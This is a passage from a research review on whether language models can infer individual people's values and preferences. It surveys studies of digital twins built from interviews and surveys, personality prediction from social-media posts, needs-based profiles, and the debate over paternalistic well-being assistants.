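None of the human checks gave people the paired examples followed by the separated test, so there is no human score to compare with the models' 30%. If people followed the value 90% of the time, the low scores would show that models interpret choices differently from people. But people might also score 30%, in which case the models would be making ordinary human assumptions.

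The closest experiment, in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022), asked people and models to sort sentences into categories X and Y by simple features. Each sentence had two features that could determine its category, such as whether it was about a person or an animal and whether it was set indoors or outdoors. The people and models saw one example of each category, which did not show which feature mattered, and then labeled a third sentence.

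When the instructions didn't name the relevant feature, people answered correctly about 50% of the time, as they would by guessing. The exception was the task where the category depended on whether a sentence contained "not", which everyone got right, perhaps because negation stands out to people. When the instructions named the feature, people made no mistakes on five of the six tasks.

People can therefore favour one of two cues very strongly or favour neither, depending on the cues. Tamkin and colleagues' results don't show whether people would favour avoiding harm over frequent feedback. But the results support judging a learner by whether it uses evidence that distinguishes between two explanations, since even the study's ideal learner scored no better than chance until it received such evidence.

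### Evidence that would settle it

A developer can supply that evidence with one well-chosen comparison. If the user compares two tools that both avoid harm and differ only in how often they give feedback, the difference in reward is b. If she has no preference, b is about zero, and the value must explain her earlier choices. The same idea works when training a model for everybody. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes adding pairs of equally good answers to the preference data. If some of these pairs differ in irrelevant features, the trained model gives those features less weight.

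When choices are compatible with more than one value, an explanation of them can also determine which value a model adopts. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on identical data expressing preferences between cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. Before that, they had trained one copy on documents that explained these preferences by a belief in affordable goods, and the other on documents that explained them by a love of American culture. The first copy went on to prefer affordable art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. However, these models were acquiring their own values rather than inferring a user's.

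Wojtowicz and colleagues use reasons to model an individual's preferences. A language model writes possible reasons for choosing each option, then condenses them into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as privacy in moral dilemmas or emotional depth in films. The preference model learns how much each dimension matters to one person and ignores all other differences between the options. After a choice, the person sees a plain-language description of what the model has inferred and can correct it.

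In experiments on moral dilemmas (450 people) and films (449 people), the method predicted new choices better than a model limited to random dimensions, and people's corrections could improve the predictions further. Random dimensions are an easy baseline to beat. The method selects dimensions for relevance rather than depth, since one of its dimensions for wine is how floral it smells. It would probably rule out alphabetical order as a reason for choosing a university, but it might keep frequent feedback as a reason for choosing software, and the user would then have to remove it.

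### Newer models and the October 2026 study

The newest models in the benchmark date from April 2025, and nobody appears to have published a rerun on models from 2026. The result for rationales is especially likely to be out of date, because current models write much more than 50 words of reasoning before they answer.

*Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) tests whether somewhat newer models, including the GPT-5 series and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, can apply a preference to a new situation where the same underlying reason holds. For instance, someone who complains about a crowded museum might also want to avoid a packed festival. Models did worse on these inferred preferences than on the ones users had expressed. For several models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a reminder to consider the user's preferences more than made up the difference. This suggests that they could make the inference but often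 didn't without a reminder. But the test doesn't set a value against a competing surface feature, so it can't show whether newer models would still follow the feature.

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (October 2026) trained four open models on one value at a time, using 49 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, and measured how each model's support for 66 values changed. They then tried to predict the side effects on other values from how similar those values were to the trained one.

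Similarity between written descriptions of the values was almost useless, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the models' internal activity when they applied the values did much better, with a correlation of 0.45 out of a possible 0.89 or so. The team also trained a model on each of 64 sets of six values. Models trained on sets whose values had more similar internal representations stuck to those values better after the researchers inserted a contrary answer into the conversation (a correlation of 0.43).

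The study does not change what the benchmark results mean, because it concerns values that developers train into a model and includes no user whose choices the model has to interpret. But researchers could use its method in a better experiment, by checking whether the internal pattern for avoiding harm appears while a model reads the lawyer's choices. If the pattern appeared and the model still chose tool B, the model would have inferred the value but given more weight to the feedback. If the pattern did not appear, the model would have failed to infer the value.

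## Simulating individual people from interviews and long surveys

Forty choices between software tools may not show what a user cares about, but a two-hour conversation about her life should reveal more. Several research teams have therefore built digital twins, language models given extensive data about one person and meant to answer new questions as that person would. To test a twin, the researchers ask the person the same questions and compare the answers.

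### Two hours of conversation

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built AI twins of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each participant about their life story and views on society, choosing follow-up questions as it went. Participants then completed the General Social Survey and a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

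To create a twin, the researchers put the interview transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate the person. They excluded 27 survey questions that resembled interview questions, so that the twin couldn't copy an answer from the transcript.

*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) cites encouraging first results on the General Social Survey. Normalised accuracy was 0.74 with demographic facts alone, 0.83 with the interview, and 0.86 with the interview and other survey answers. In November 2026, Park and colleagues published new results using Claude Opus 5.5 instead of the older GPT-4o. The table shows how many answers to 150 survey questions each method predicted correctly.

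| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Most common answer among participants | 59.3% |
| Twin with a paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Twin with demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Twin with other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model with both, also trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
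| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Normalised accuracy is now about 0.92 (72.8 / 79.5) for the best twins without special training. Giving everybody the most common answer would already score 0.75, so a more informative measure is how much of the gap between accuracy from demographics alone and people's own consistency is closed. That gap is 19.1 points. The interview closes 9 of them (47%), and the interview and survey answers together close 12.4 (65%). This is strong evidence that a model can learn things about a person that her demographics don't reveal.

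This is weaker evidence that the model learns a participant's values, because the transcripts state the answers to about one in ten survey questions and give some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work, which a model can infer without knowing what she cares about.

A good description can be short. Twins that received a random fifth of the transcript still scored 67.1%, and twins that received a bulleted summary scored 68.7%. But the paragraphs that participants wrote about themselves were no more useful than demographic facts. These results are encouraging for short value profiles, provided the profiles are based on answers to good questions.

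The twins predicted people's choices poorly in games played for money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed twins were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for twins given demographic facts and 0.28 for a program that always predicts the average choice. When participants played again, their own choices differed from their first ones by 0.21 on average. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how those values affect behaviour when incentives are involved.

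Three of the researchers later founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, but they had already designed the study and collected the data.

### The same people in 19 new studies

The interviews are private, so other researchers mostly work with Twin-2K-500, a public dataset that Olivier Toubia and colleagues at Columbia University released in 2025. It contains the answers of 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions, including questions about their personality, cognitive abilities, economic preferences and shopping. Digital twins, which are language models with one person's answers in the prompt, correctly predicted 72% of held-out answers. That is 88% of the rate at which people gave the same answers when asked again. However, this first test didn't compare the twins with models given only demographics, and it used well-known experiments that the model could have encountered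 in training.

Peng, Gui and colleagues ran a much harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025; published in *Science Advances* in 2026). They invited the same people back for 19 new preregistered studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a news article or apply for a job. Twins based on GPT-4.1 answered the same questions.

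Accuracy has a different meaning here, because a near miss earns partial credit:

accuracy = 1 − (distance between the two answers) / (length of the scale)

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
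|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The 500 answers improved accuracy by only 0.014 over no information at all, and the difference from demographic facts was not statistically significant. The correlation rose more clearly but remained low. (It isn't zero for the model without information because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question, and the model reacted to those differences.)

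### Two kinds of correlation

Peng and colleagues point out that Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations in their original study but calculated them differently. For each person, Park and colleagues checked whether the twin gave high answers to the same questions as the person did. For each question, Peng and colleagues checked whether the people who gave high answers had twins who also did.

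An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Ana, Ben and Chloe each rate their trust in four groups from 1 to 7, and their simulated twins do the same.

| Trust in | Ana | Her twin | Ben | His twin | Chloe | Her twin | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Doctors | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Strangers | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
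| Advertisers | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| **Correlation across questions** | 0.89 | | 0.89 | | 0.97 | | |

The twins look very accurate when compared across questions. They all trust families more than advertisers, as nearly everyone does, and their answers are never off by more than one point, which gives an accuracy of 0.83. But their answers don't help predict, on any question, which of the three people is more trusting than the others.

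Ben's twin correlates more strongly with Ana's answers (0.98) than her own twin does (0.89). A model can therefore have a high correlation across questions even if it has learned only what people in general are like. To show that a model can tell individuals apart, researchers need to measure the correlation across people.

Correlation across people can also improve while accuracy stays the same. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate how much they feel they lack control at 2 and 4. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, while full twins answer 3 and 5. Both sets of answers are off by one point per person, but only the full twins get the order right. Something similar happened in one of the 19 studies, where full twins raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56 but accuracy only from 0.89 to 0.91.

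The right measure depends on the use. A company that wants to know which customers would most like a product only needs to rank them correctly. An assistant that decides how much risk to take with Dana's savings also needs to estimate her level of risk tolerance accurately.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which the twins' answers differed systematically from people's. They call the first insufficient individuation. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers the model gave without any personal information (0.175 away on a scale from 0 to 1) than to the answers of the people they represented (0.252 away).

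The second is stereotyping. Full twins were closest to the twins given only demographic facts (a distance of 0.132), which suggests that the full twins made little use of the other answers.

Both findings could occur even if the twins made good use of their data. As with the predictions of life satisfaction that Powdthavee studied, answers close to the typical one may reflect a lack of useful information. The full twins also had the same demographic facts as the demographics-only twins, so the two were bound to resemble each other.

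The third distortion is representation bias. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. Some of this may be because some groups are more predictable than others. In the study by Park and colleagues, the best twins' accuracy differed by 2.7 points between education groups, and people's own consistency differed by 3.5 points.

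The fourth is ideological bias. Compared with the real participants, the twins were more trusting of other people, more willing to pay taxes for healthcare, more accepting of hiring by algorithm and less bothered by targeted advertising. Caution can't explain these errors, because they consistently shift the answers towards particular views.

The fifth is hyper-rationality. On questions with a correct answer, twins tended to answer perfectly, unlike their human counterparts. They also showed fewer of the usual biases in judgement, unless the experiment was familiar from training. For example, people tend to stick with a preselected option. The twins did so strongly in a famous published experiment but not in a new one, probably because the model's training data included the published result. An assistant that used such a twin to judge what Dana understands about hidden fees would overestimate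 her knowledge.

### Is the model or the data to blame?

To find out, Peng and colleagues trained a conventional machine-learning program on the same 500 answers. Unlike the twins, this program could also learn from other participants' answers to the question it had to predict. Its average correlation across people stayed below 0.29 even with 650 participants to learn from. The twins did as well as the program did when it learned from about 180.

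The language model therefore seems to have used its information fairly well, but the 500 answers didn't contain much about these outcomes. Better models may not help much. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among others, and their best set-up, which used GPT-4.1, reached a correlation of 0.23.

In the new version of the interview study, Park and colleagues checked their twins for the same kinds of distortion and got more favourable results. Twins with only demographic facts gave the same answer as a twin with no personal information 75% of the time, and the same answer as the real person 61% of the time. For twins with interviews and survey answers, the figures were 64% and 73%, so these twins were more like the person they simulated than like the average person. The spread of their answers also rose from 70% to 87% of the spread in real people's answers. Hyper-rationality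 in the economic games didn't improve.

The two studies' results most likely differ because the twins had to predict different things. The General Social Survey covers subjects such as religion, politics and family, which people discuss in a two-hour interview about their lives. The 19 new studies measured reactions to unfamiliar situations, and a personality test gives little information about whether someone will share a particular article.

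Kinzinger and Hartmann's own experiment fits this explanation. They built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed households since 1984 and was not designed to simulate individuals. They gave three small open models up to 766 facts and answers per person and had them predict 183 other answers. The best correlation across people was 0.59, compared with 0.30 when the same model had only demographic facts. The best accuracy was 78.8%, compared with 74.8% with only demographic facts.

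A correlation of 0.59 is three times what Peng and colleagues found, but many of the German questions were about people's circumstances, such as their job, housing or migration history. Only about 7 of the 183 test questions were about attitudes, values or personality, so the result doesn't show that such data would reveal what someone values.

The German study also compared raw answers with written summaries. One woman had said that getting annoyed at interruptions did not apply to her "at all", the lowest of six points on the scale. Her summary recorded only that she doesn't get annoyed, not how strongly she had answered. With all the data available, every model was more accurate with raw answers than with summaries, by up to 9.8 points. Sorensen and colleagues found a similar loss when they condensed people's ratings into value profiles.

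### Choosing the relevant answers

If most of a person's 500 answers are irrelevant to a question, a digital twin might do better with only the relevant ones. Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026) tested this in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, using 40 questions from Twin-2K-500 about whether the person would buy a product at a given price.

Their system first proposed six characteristics that might influence such decisions. It then checked, on 20 people and 20 products, whether information about each characteristic improved predictions. The two that passed were how much trouble a person has limiting their spending and how much they dislike brands that everybody buys. Seven survey answers were enough to describe both. The system also wrote rules for when each characteristic matters, so that a dislike of popular brands counts only when a product is clearly popular or clearly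 unusual.

The researchers then tested the result on 30 other people and 20 other products. Participants had answered the purchase questions twice, and the researchers scored the predictions against both sets of answers. GPT-5.4 nano predicted 57.3% and 55.8% of choices correctly with the full survey in its prompt, and 62.3% and 62.6% with the seven answers and the rules. Larger models with the full survey did no better than this.

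The improvement is modest, since random guessing would be right 50% of the time and people repeated 85% of their own choices. The system also learned its rules from other people's purchases, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from choosing relevant answers and how much came from the rules.

Kinzinger and Hartmann's finding that more information generally improved predictions seems to contradict this result. But they ranked survey questions by how much people's answers varied, not by their relevance to what the twin had to predict, and this ranking worked no better than a random order. Relevance also helped in Li and colleagues' test with five earlier survey answers.

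Deng and colleagues' description also has a practical advantage for an assistant, because a user could read and correct it. She could see that it describes her as careful with money and indifferent to brands, and which seven answers this is based on.

### Can twins replace missing participants?

Researchers hope that digital twins will let them run studies with fewer people. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) asked what would happen if a study had 10% fewer participants than planned and used twins to make up the difference.

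Statisticians can combine human and simulated answers without treating the simulated ones as real. They use the people who have both a real answer and a twin's answer to measure the twins' errors, and then correct for those errors. This removes any consistent bias. How much the twins add to the precision of the result depends on ρ, the correlation across people within each experimental group:

largest possible reduction in variance ≈ ρ²

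Twins can make up for a missing tenth of the participants only if ρ² is greater than 0.10, which requires a ρ of at least about 0.32. Wang and colleagues calculated ρ for 12 classic experiments in Twin-2K-500, using the dataset's original twins. The median was 0.03 and the highest was 0.26. In 500 simulated repetitions of each full-sized experiment, the twins never made up the shortfall.

A twin can look better than it is if it predicts how people react on average but not how they differ. One experiment tested framing, the effect of a problem's wording on people's decisions. Changing the wording shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' answers by 0.94, so the twins seem to have reproduced the average effect quite well. But ρ was 0.003, so they gave practically no information about who would answer higher or lower than others who saw the same wording.

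Newer models did somewhat better in a second test, on how Democrats and Republicans see each other. GPT-5.4 reached an average ρ of 0.22. But no model reduced the variance by more than 6.9%, even in a calculation that favoured the twins, and richer descriptions of the participants didn't reliably improve the results.

This is a demanding standard for an assistant, which doesn't need precise estimates for a whole population. But personalisation also depends on ρ. If ρ is close to zero, an assistant can use Dana's twin to predict how people in general would respond to her situation, but the twin provides almost no information about Dana.

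### When a generic model predicts people better than another person does

Knowing how people in general would respond can still be useful. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed about 3,000 Americans pairs of invented life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. In one story, Mia tours the South in a folk band with her brothers, collects cowboy boots and never marries. The researchers varied details such as income and age at death, and gave the same pairs to GPT-5.4, telling it only that it was an adult American.

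Two people who saw the same pair of lives chose the same one 61% of the time. GPT-5.4, with no information about the person, matched a person's choice more often, 66% of the time when it answered immediately and 68% when it reasoned first. People who saw the same pair again four weeks later repeated their own choice 74% of the time.

GPT-5.4 could predict a person's choices better than another participant does by naming the life most people prefer, even if it doesn't understand people better than they understand each other. Suppose 71 out of 100 people choose the first of two lives. A program that always names the first life is right 71% of the time. Another participant, chosen at random, agrees with a given person only about 59% of the time (0.71 × 0.71 + 0.29 × 0.29), because she may have unusual tastes or have answered carelessly. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.4 identified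 the life most people prefer in 86% to 92% of pairs, which would be enough to beat another participant.

A model of the individual could in principle do much better. The researchers estimate that people answer as if at random about 30% of the time. Someone who knew every participant's true preferences would therefore predict about 85% of choices, because they would get the 70% that reflect those preferences and half of the rest by luck. Knowing only which life most people prefer would be enough to predict about 71%.

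The researchers tried to capture some of that difference by giving GPT-5.4 each participant's age, sex, marital status, number of children and ratings of eight statements. Several of the statements are close to values, such as "Living a long life is very important to me", and bear directly on the choices between lives. People also rated them fairly consistently, with correlations above 0.6 between the two surveys.

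The extra information changed many of GPT-5.4's choices but hardly improved its predictions. Agreement rose from 66% to 68% when the model answered immediately and fell from 68% to 67% when it reasoned first. Eight ratings may be too thin a description of a person, and the experiment did not test a richer one. Another possible explanation, offered by Abdel Haq and colleagues, is that much of the text used to train language models contains little information about who wrote it. A model could learn from such text which lives people admire without learning which individuals would choose differently.

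## Predicting people from personality traits and needs

Ratings of eight statements barely helped GPT-5.4 predict which life someone would choose. A fuller model of a person might also cover their traits and needs.

### Different motives behind the same choice

In 2022 the psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that alignment researchers should distinguish between many kinds of motive. He wrote that drives, emotions, tastes, social norms and sacred values work by different psychological mechanisms, and that utility theory obscures this by putting them all on one scale. Suppose three people turn down a beef stew. One is allergic to beef, one worries about the climate and one is a Hindu who regards cows as sacred. A reward model trained only on the refusals gives the stew the same low score for all three.

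Knowing each person's kind of motive would help an AI predict what they will do next. An allergy drug might change the first person's answer but not the others'. A large discount might tempt the second person, but people rarely trade sacred values for money. Miller adds that religion predicts a person's diet better than it predicts their taste in films. People also show off their political virtue more than their preference for a particular aeroplane seat, so an AI should take some statements more literally than others.

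A researcher who works on value learning objected that a utility function can represent all of this, as long as the difference affects behaviour. For example, it could give the Hindu's stew a penalty too large for any discount to outweigh. If the difference never affected behaviour, recording it would only add a label. Miller agreed that a label is useless unless it changes how the AI learns or decides, and the researcher agreed that treating values differently could help an AI learn them faster and better. Researchers could test the remaining claim, that treating values differently helps an AI learn from limited data, but Miller reports no experiment.

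They also disagreed about where the categories should come from. The critic thought Miller was relying on programmers to design them by hand, and that these would be no easier to check than categories an AI had learned. Miller denied wanting programmers to do this. He accepted that a powerful enough system might work out the categories from human behaviour alone, but asked how anyone would know whether it had got them right.

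### The Big Five

Psychologists have studied traits for more than a century, starting from the idea that lasting differences between people leave their mark on language. They collected words that describe character and looked for groups of words that tend to apply to the same people. Five broad groups kept appearing, now known as the Big Five:

- **Openness:** curiosity, imagination and interest in new ideas
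- **Conscientiousness:** orderliness and self-discipline
- **Extraversion:** sociability, assertiveness and energy
- **Agreeableness:** kindness, trust and willingness to cooperate
- **Neuroticism:** a tendency to worry and to feel low or upset

Each trait is a scale, and most people fall near the middle. A common questionnaire, the BFI-2, has 60 statements, 12 for each trait. People rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5, and their score on a trait is the average for its 12 statements.

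Lake and colleagues found that traits were more stable than values over two years, which makes traits attractive for modeling a person. But an assistant can't tell from a trait what it should aim for. For example, if Dana scores low on conscientiousness, the assistant should not take that as a reason to help her miss deadlines.

### Reading personality from Facebook posts

A user is more likely to have written posts than to have filled in a personality questionnaire. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can infer traits from posts. They had real trait scores for 125 Facebook users and about 870 words of posts per person. GPT-4 and three small open models read each user's posts and answered the BFI-2, a personality questionnaire, as that user.

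The researchers measured the average distance between predicted and real scores. These are the errors for openness when the models answered one statement at a time:

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the person's posts | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 without them | 0.58 |
| Gemma 7B with the person's posts | 0.49 |
| Gemma 7B without them | 0.47 |
| Random draw from the scores of a large population | 0.68 |

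Gemma did slightly better when given no information about the person, so an error of half a point on a five-point scale is less impressive than it looks. The main baseline, a random draw, is also easy to beat. If scores follow a bell curve, drawing at random gives an average error about 41% larger than predicting the population average for everyone, so a model can beat this baseline without distinguishing between people.

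An invented example shows how average error hides the problem. Ten people take an extraversion test. One program guesses 3.5 for everyone without reading their posts, while another reads the posts and is always off by half a point.

| People | Real score | Error when guessing 3.5 | Error after reading posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 very introverted | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 slightly introverted | 3.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
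| 4 slightly extraverted | 3.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 1 very extraverted | 5.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| **Average** | 3.5 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

The averages are almost equal, even though the first program has learned nothing about anyone. The difference between the programs appears only for the two people with extreme scores, for whom a personal model would also matter most.

Di Cursi and colleagues therefore split users by their real scores. GPT-4's error for openness was 0.50 overall, but about 1.1 for the lowest quarter of scores, 0.4 for the middle half and 0.2 for the highest quarter. For the lowest quarter, it did worse than the random draw. The users as a whole were unusually open, with a typical score of 4.25, so GPT-4 could have got these results by describing nearly everybody as open-minded. Across traits and models, predictions for people with extreme scores often stayed close to the average, or were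 good at one end of the scale and poor at the other. GPT-4's predictions of agreeableness were among the few exceptions.

A model with little information can't entirely avoid predicting scores near the average, as with Powdthavee's predictions of life satisfaction. The correlation across people would better show whether the posts helped, but the researchers left it out because they consider it less informative when scores cover a narrow range. That seems a mistake, since the purpose of a digital twin is to tell people apart.

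More text didn't reliably help either. When the researchers fed GPT-4 the six longest sets of posts piece by piece, its errors sometimes fell, sometimes rose and sometimes hardly changed.

### When the model already knows the scores

In another test, the models received a person's five real trait scores and no posts, then filled in the questionnaire to match. This should be much easier, because the models don't have to infer anything from text. GPT-4 did well on extraversion and neuroticism, even for people with very high or low scores. For many of these people, the small models still gave answers that were too close to average.

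This is a separate risk for anyone building an individual value model, because an AI can fail to act on a description even when the description is accurate. However, GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the researchers expect that newer models may do better. The twins that Park and colleagues built with a newer model kept most of the variation in people's real answers, although they were based on two-hour interviews rather than Facebook posts.

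Predicting someone's questionnaire answers is also only a step towards helping them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested the next step by having 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had a written profile of each person, based on a long survey of their Big Five traits, Schwartz values, moral views, goals and recent life events. Another group's chatbot had summaries of earlier conversations, and the rest of the participants used one with no personal information.

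People noticed the personalisation but did not rate the chatbot as more competent or its answers as more appropriate. Its perceived usefulness rose at about the same rate in all three groups. After the first day, people in the profile group were less willing to take its advice than those without personalisation, by about 0.4 standard deviations, though this gap gradually closed. The profile itself was probably not the main cause, because the group with conversation summaries showed a similar drop on the first day, when there was nothing yet to summarise. Both chatbots had instructions to tailor their answers, which may have been enough to make people less willing to take their advice.

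The experiment shows that a detailed description of someone doesn't necessarily make advice seem better to that person. It can't isolate the effect of the trait scores, because they were one part of a long profile.

### Two theories of what people need

Abraham Maslow proposed in 1943 that people have five kinds of need: physiological needs (such as food and water), safety, belonging, esteem, and self-actualisation, which means developing one's full potential. He arranged them in a hierarchy, in which the higher needs become pressing only once a person has largely met the lower ones. Someone who is starving, for example, thinks mainly about food.

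Maslow's list of needs has held up better than the order he put them in. In 2011 the psychologists Louis Tay and Ed Diener published an analysis of survey data from more than 60,000 people in 123 countries. All over the world, people who could meet more of their needs reported greater well-being. People also tended to secure food and safety first, as Maslow expected. But those who had friendship and respect reported greater well-being even when they lacked basic necessities. An assistant would therefore be wrong to follow the hierarchy strictly and ignore a user's loneliness until she had sorted out her rent.

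In self-determination theory, developed by Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, people have three needs, which are not ranked in a hierarchy. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) describes autonomy as the need to experience one's actions as self-directed and in line with one's values, competence as the need to feel capable, and relatedness as the need for connection with others. The theory predicts that people do better when their surroundings support all three.

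A 2015 study led by the psychologist Beiwen Chen surveyed about 1,000 young people in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. Those who felt more autonomous, competent and connected reported greater well-being, and the relationship was about as strong for people who had little desire for these things. This is what one would expect if they are needs rather than just wants. The evidence is correlational, though, and being happy may make people feel more capable and connected.

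### A student experiment with needs profiles

Little research has tested whether an AI can use a description of someone's needs. *Can Social Concepts Support Value Conflict Resolution in Language Models?* (Biro, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, tested this on two small versions of Google's Gemma 3n, 2B and 4B. The thesis has no human answers to compare with the models' answers.

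Another model wrote 616 dilemmas by combining 56 of Schwartz's values with 11 areas of life. In one, a person is recovering from burnout. Her therapist recommends solitude, but her family and friends want to surround her with support. The value at stake is a sense of belonging, and six possible actions range from spending all her time with the group (−2.5) to telling them that their help is an intrusion (+2.5), in steps of one point. The models predicted which action a person would choose, with or without a profile that rated each of Maslow's five needs from 1 to 5. The effect of a profile is

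shift = average choice with the profile − average choice without it

Each model answered three times. If, for example, its choices were −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5 without a profile, and −1.5, −0.5 and −0.5 with one, the averages would be −0.17 and −0.83. The shift would be −0.67, or two thirds of a step towards belonging.

Most real shifts were far smaller. Profiles dominated by physiological needs, safety or belonging generally changed the average choice by less than 0.05. The largest effect came from a profile dominated by esteem, which shifted the 2B model's average choice by 0.56 but the 4B model's by only 0.05. The thesis describes this as a move towards the value at stake, but by its own formula a positive number means a move away. Many of the 2B model's large shifts under this profile came with less consistent answers, so some of the effect may be confusion.

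These averages could understate how much the models used the profiles. A strong need for belonging should push someone towards her friends in the burnout dilemma, but away from the value at stake in a dilemma about privacy, and the two shifts would cancel out in the average. The thesis also counts large shifts in individual dilemmas. A profile moved the choice by a full step or more in only about 5% of some 16,000 combinations of model, profile and dilemma, which suggests that cancelling isn't the main reason the averages are small.

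Without human answers, we can't tell whether even those shifts were improvements. Perhaps people with a strong need for safety choose much like everyone else in these dilemmas. A proper test would measure people's needs, ask them to resolve the same dilemmas, and check whether each person's own profile predicts their choices better than another person's profile does. It would also need larger models.

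### Evidence about needs and well-being

Other studies test whether a chatbot supports people's needs, not whether it can predict behaviour from them. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026) used a questionnaire based on self-determination theory to score four models as advisers. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored highest on autonomy and relatedness, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on competence. But the seven people seeking advice were simulated, and GPT-5.4 filled in the questionnaire, so the scores are one model's estimate of how a conversation might affect someone.

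In *Supporting Construction Worker Well-Being with a Multi-Agent Conversational AI System* (2025), real people rated a chat system with several AI characters higher than a simpler one for competence (3.86 against 3.25) and autonomy (4.14 against 3.50), though the difference for autonomy was not quite statistically significant. These ratings measure how people felt about using the system, not whether it improved their working lives.

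A much larger trial followed people for longer. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, recruited 2,302 people in Britain for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group talked about hobbies. For half of those seeking advice, the model had their personal details, questionnaire answers and responses to questions about the area they chose.

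Two to three weeks later, 78% of people given personalised advice said they had followed it, compared with 74% of those given general advice, and the personalised group also reported higher well-being. This is encouraging for individual models, but the profiles in the DeepMind trial showed no benefit. One possible reason for the difference is that GPT-4o had information about the problem under discussion, while the DeepMind profile described the person only in general terms. However, people who discussed their problems were no better off overall in the long run than those who chatted about hobbies. Neither trial gave the AI a separate description of needs, so the specific case for modelling needs remains largely untested.

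### Help that nobody asked for

Needs, unlike traits, bear on what an AI should aim for, because a need can be a reason to help Dana do something she is not inclined to do. An assistant that waits for her to ask will not mention at midnight that she needs sleep. People can be least likely to ask for help when they need it most, because they are ashamed or because exhaustion or illness clouds their judgement.

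Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, describe a user who keeps asking whether someone is romantically interested in her. The comforting answer is that he is probably just busy. That answer may be reasonable on any one evening, and it would be preferred to a blunter one in a comparison, but repeating it for weeks delays an honest look at the situation. A good friend would eventually speak up, and the paper argues that people trust mentors and therapists partly because they are willing to say unwelcome things.

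An obvious objection to aligning AI with people's needs is that it is paternalistic, meaning that it overrides or steers a person's choices for her own good without her consent. A company that decides what its users need can present its own moral views or commercial interests as care. It can also be wrong about the individual. If a model's estimate of someone's openness can be off by more than a point on a five-point scale, its prediction that she is lonely is a poor reason to interfere in her life. Personal knowledge can also be misused. Akbulut and colleagues cite research in which messages ChatGPT tailored to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive than generic ones.

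Anderson and colleagues propose to limit paternalism through consent, openness and the right to refuse. They want developers to offer at least one optional mode that aims at long-term well-being. The user would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge who does as she asks, a collaborator who thinks with her or a coach who challenges her. A coach who disagreed with her would explain why in terms of her own goals, and she could overrule it. Developers could judge the mode by asking people days or weeks later whether they regret a decision or have made progress. Anderson and colleagues concede that some paternalism would remain, because the default setting and even the names of the modes influence what people choose.

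### Positive Alignment

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, May 2026) argues more broadly that alignment research has concentrated on preventing harm and should also help people to flourish. The paper, whose authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, compares this shift to the one in psychology, which once focused on mental illness and later began to study what makes life go well.

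Philosophers disagree about what a good life is. Some equate it with happiness, others with satisfied desires, with goods such as friendship and knowledge that matter whether or not a person wants them, or with developing virtues and abilities. Laukkonen and colleagues decline to choose between these views and want people and communities to define flourishing for themselves. They distinguish guidance that a user has authorised, to bring her actions into line with her larger goals, from goals that somebody else imposes on her.

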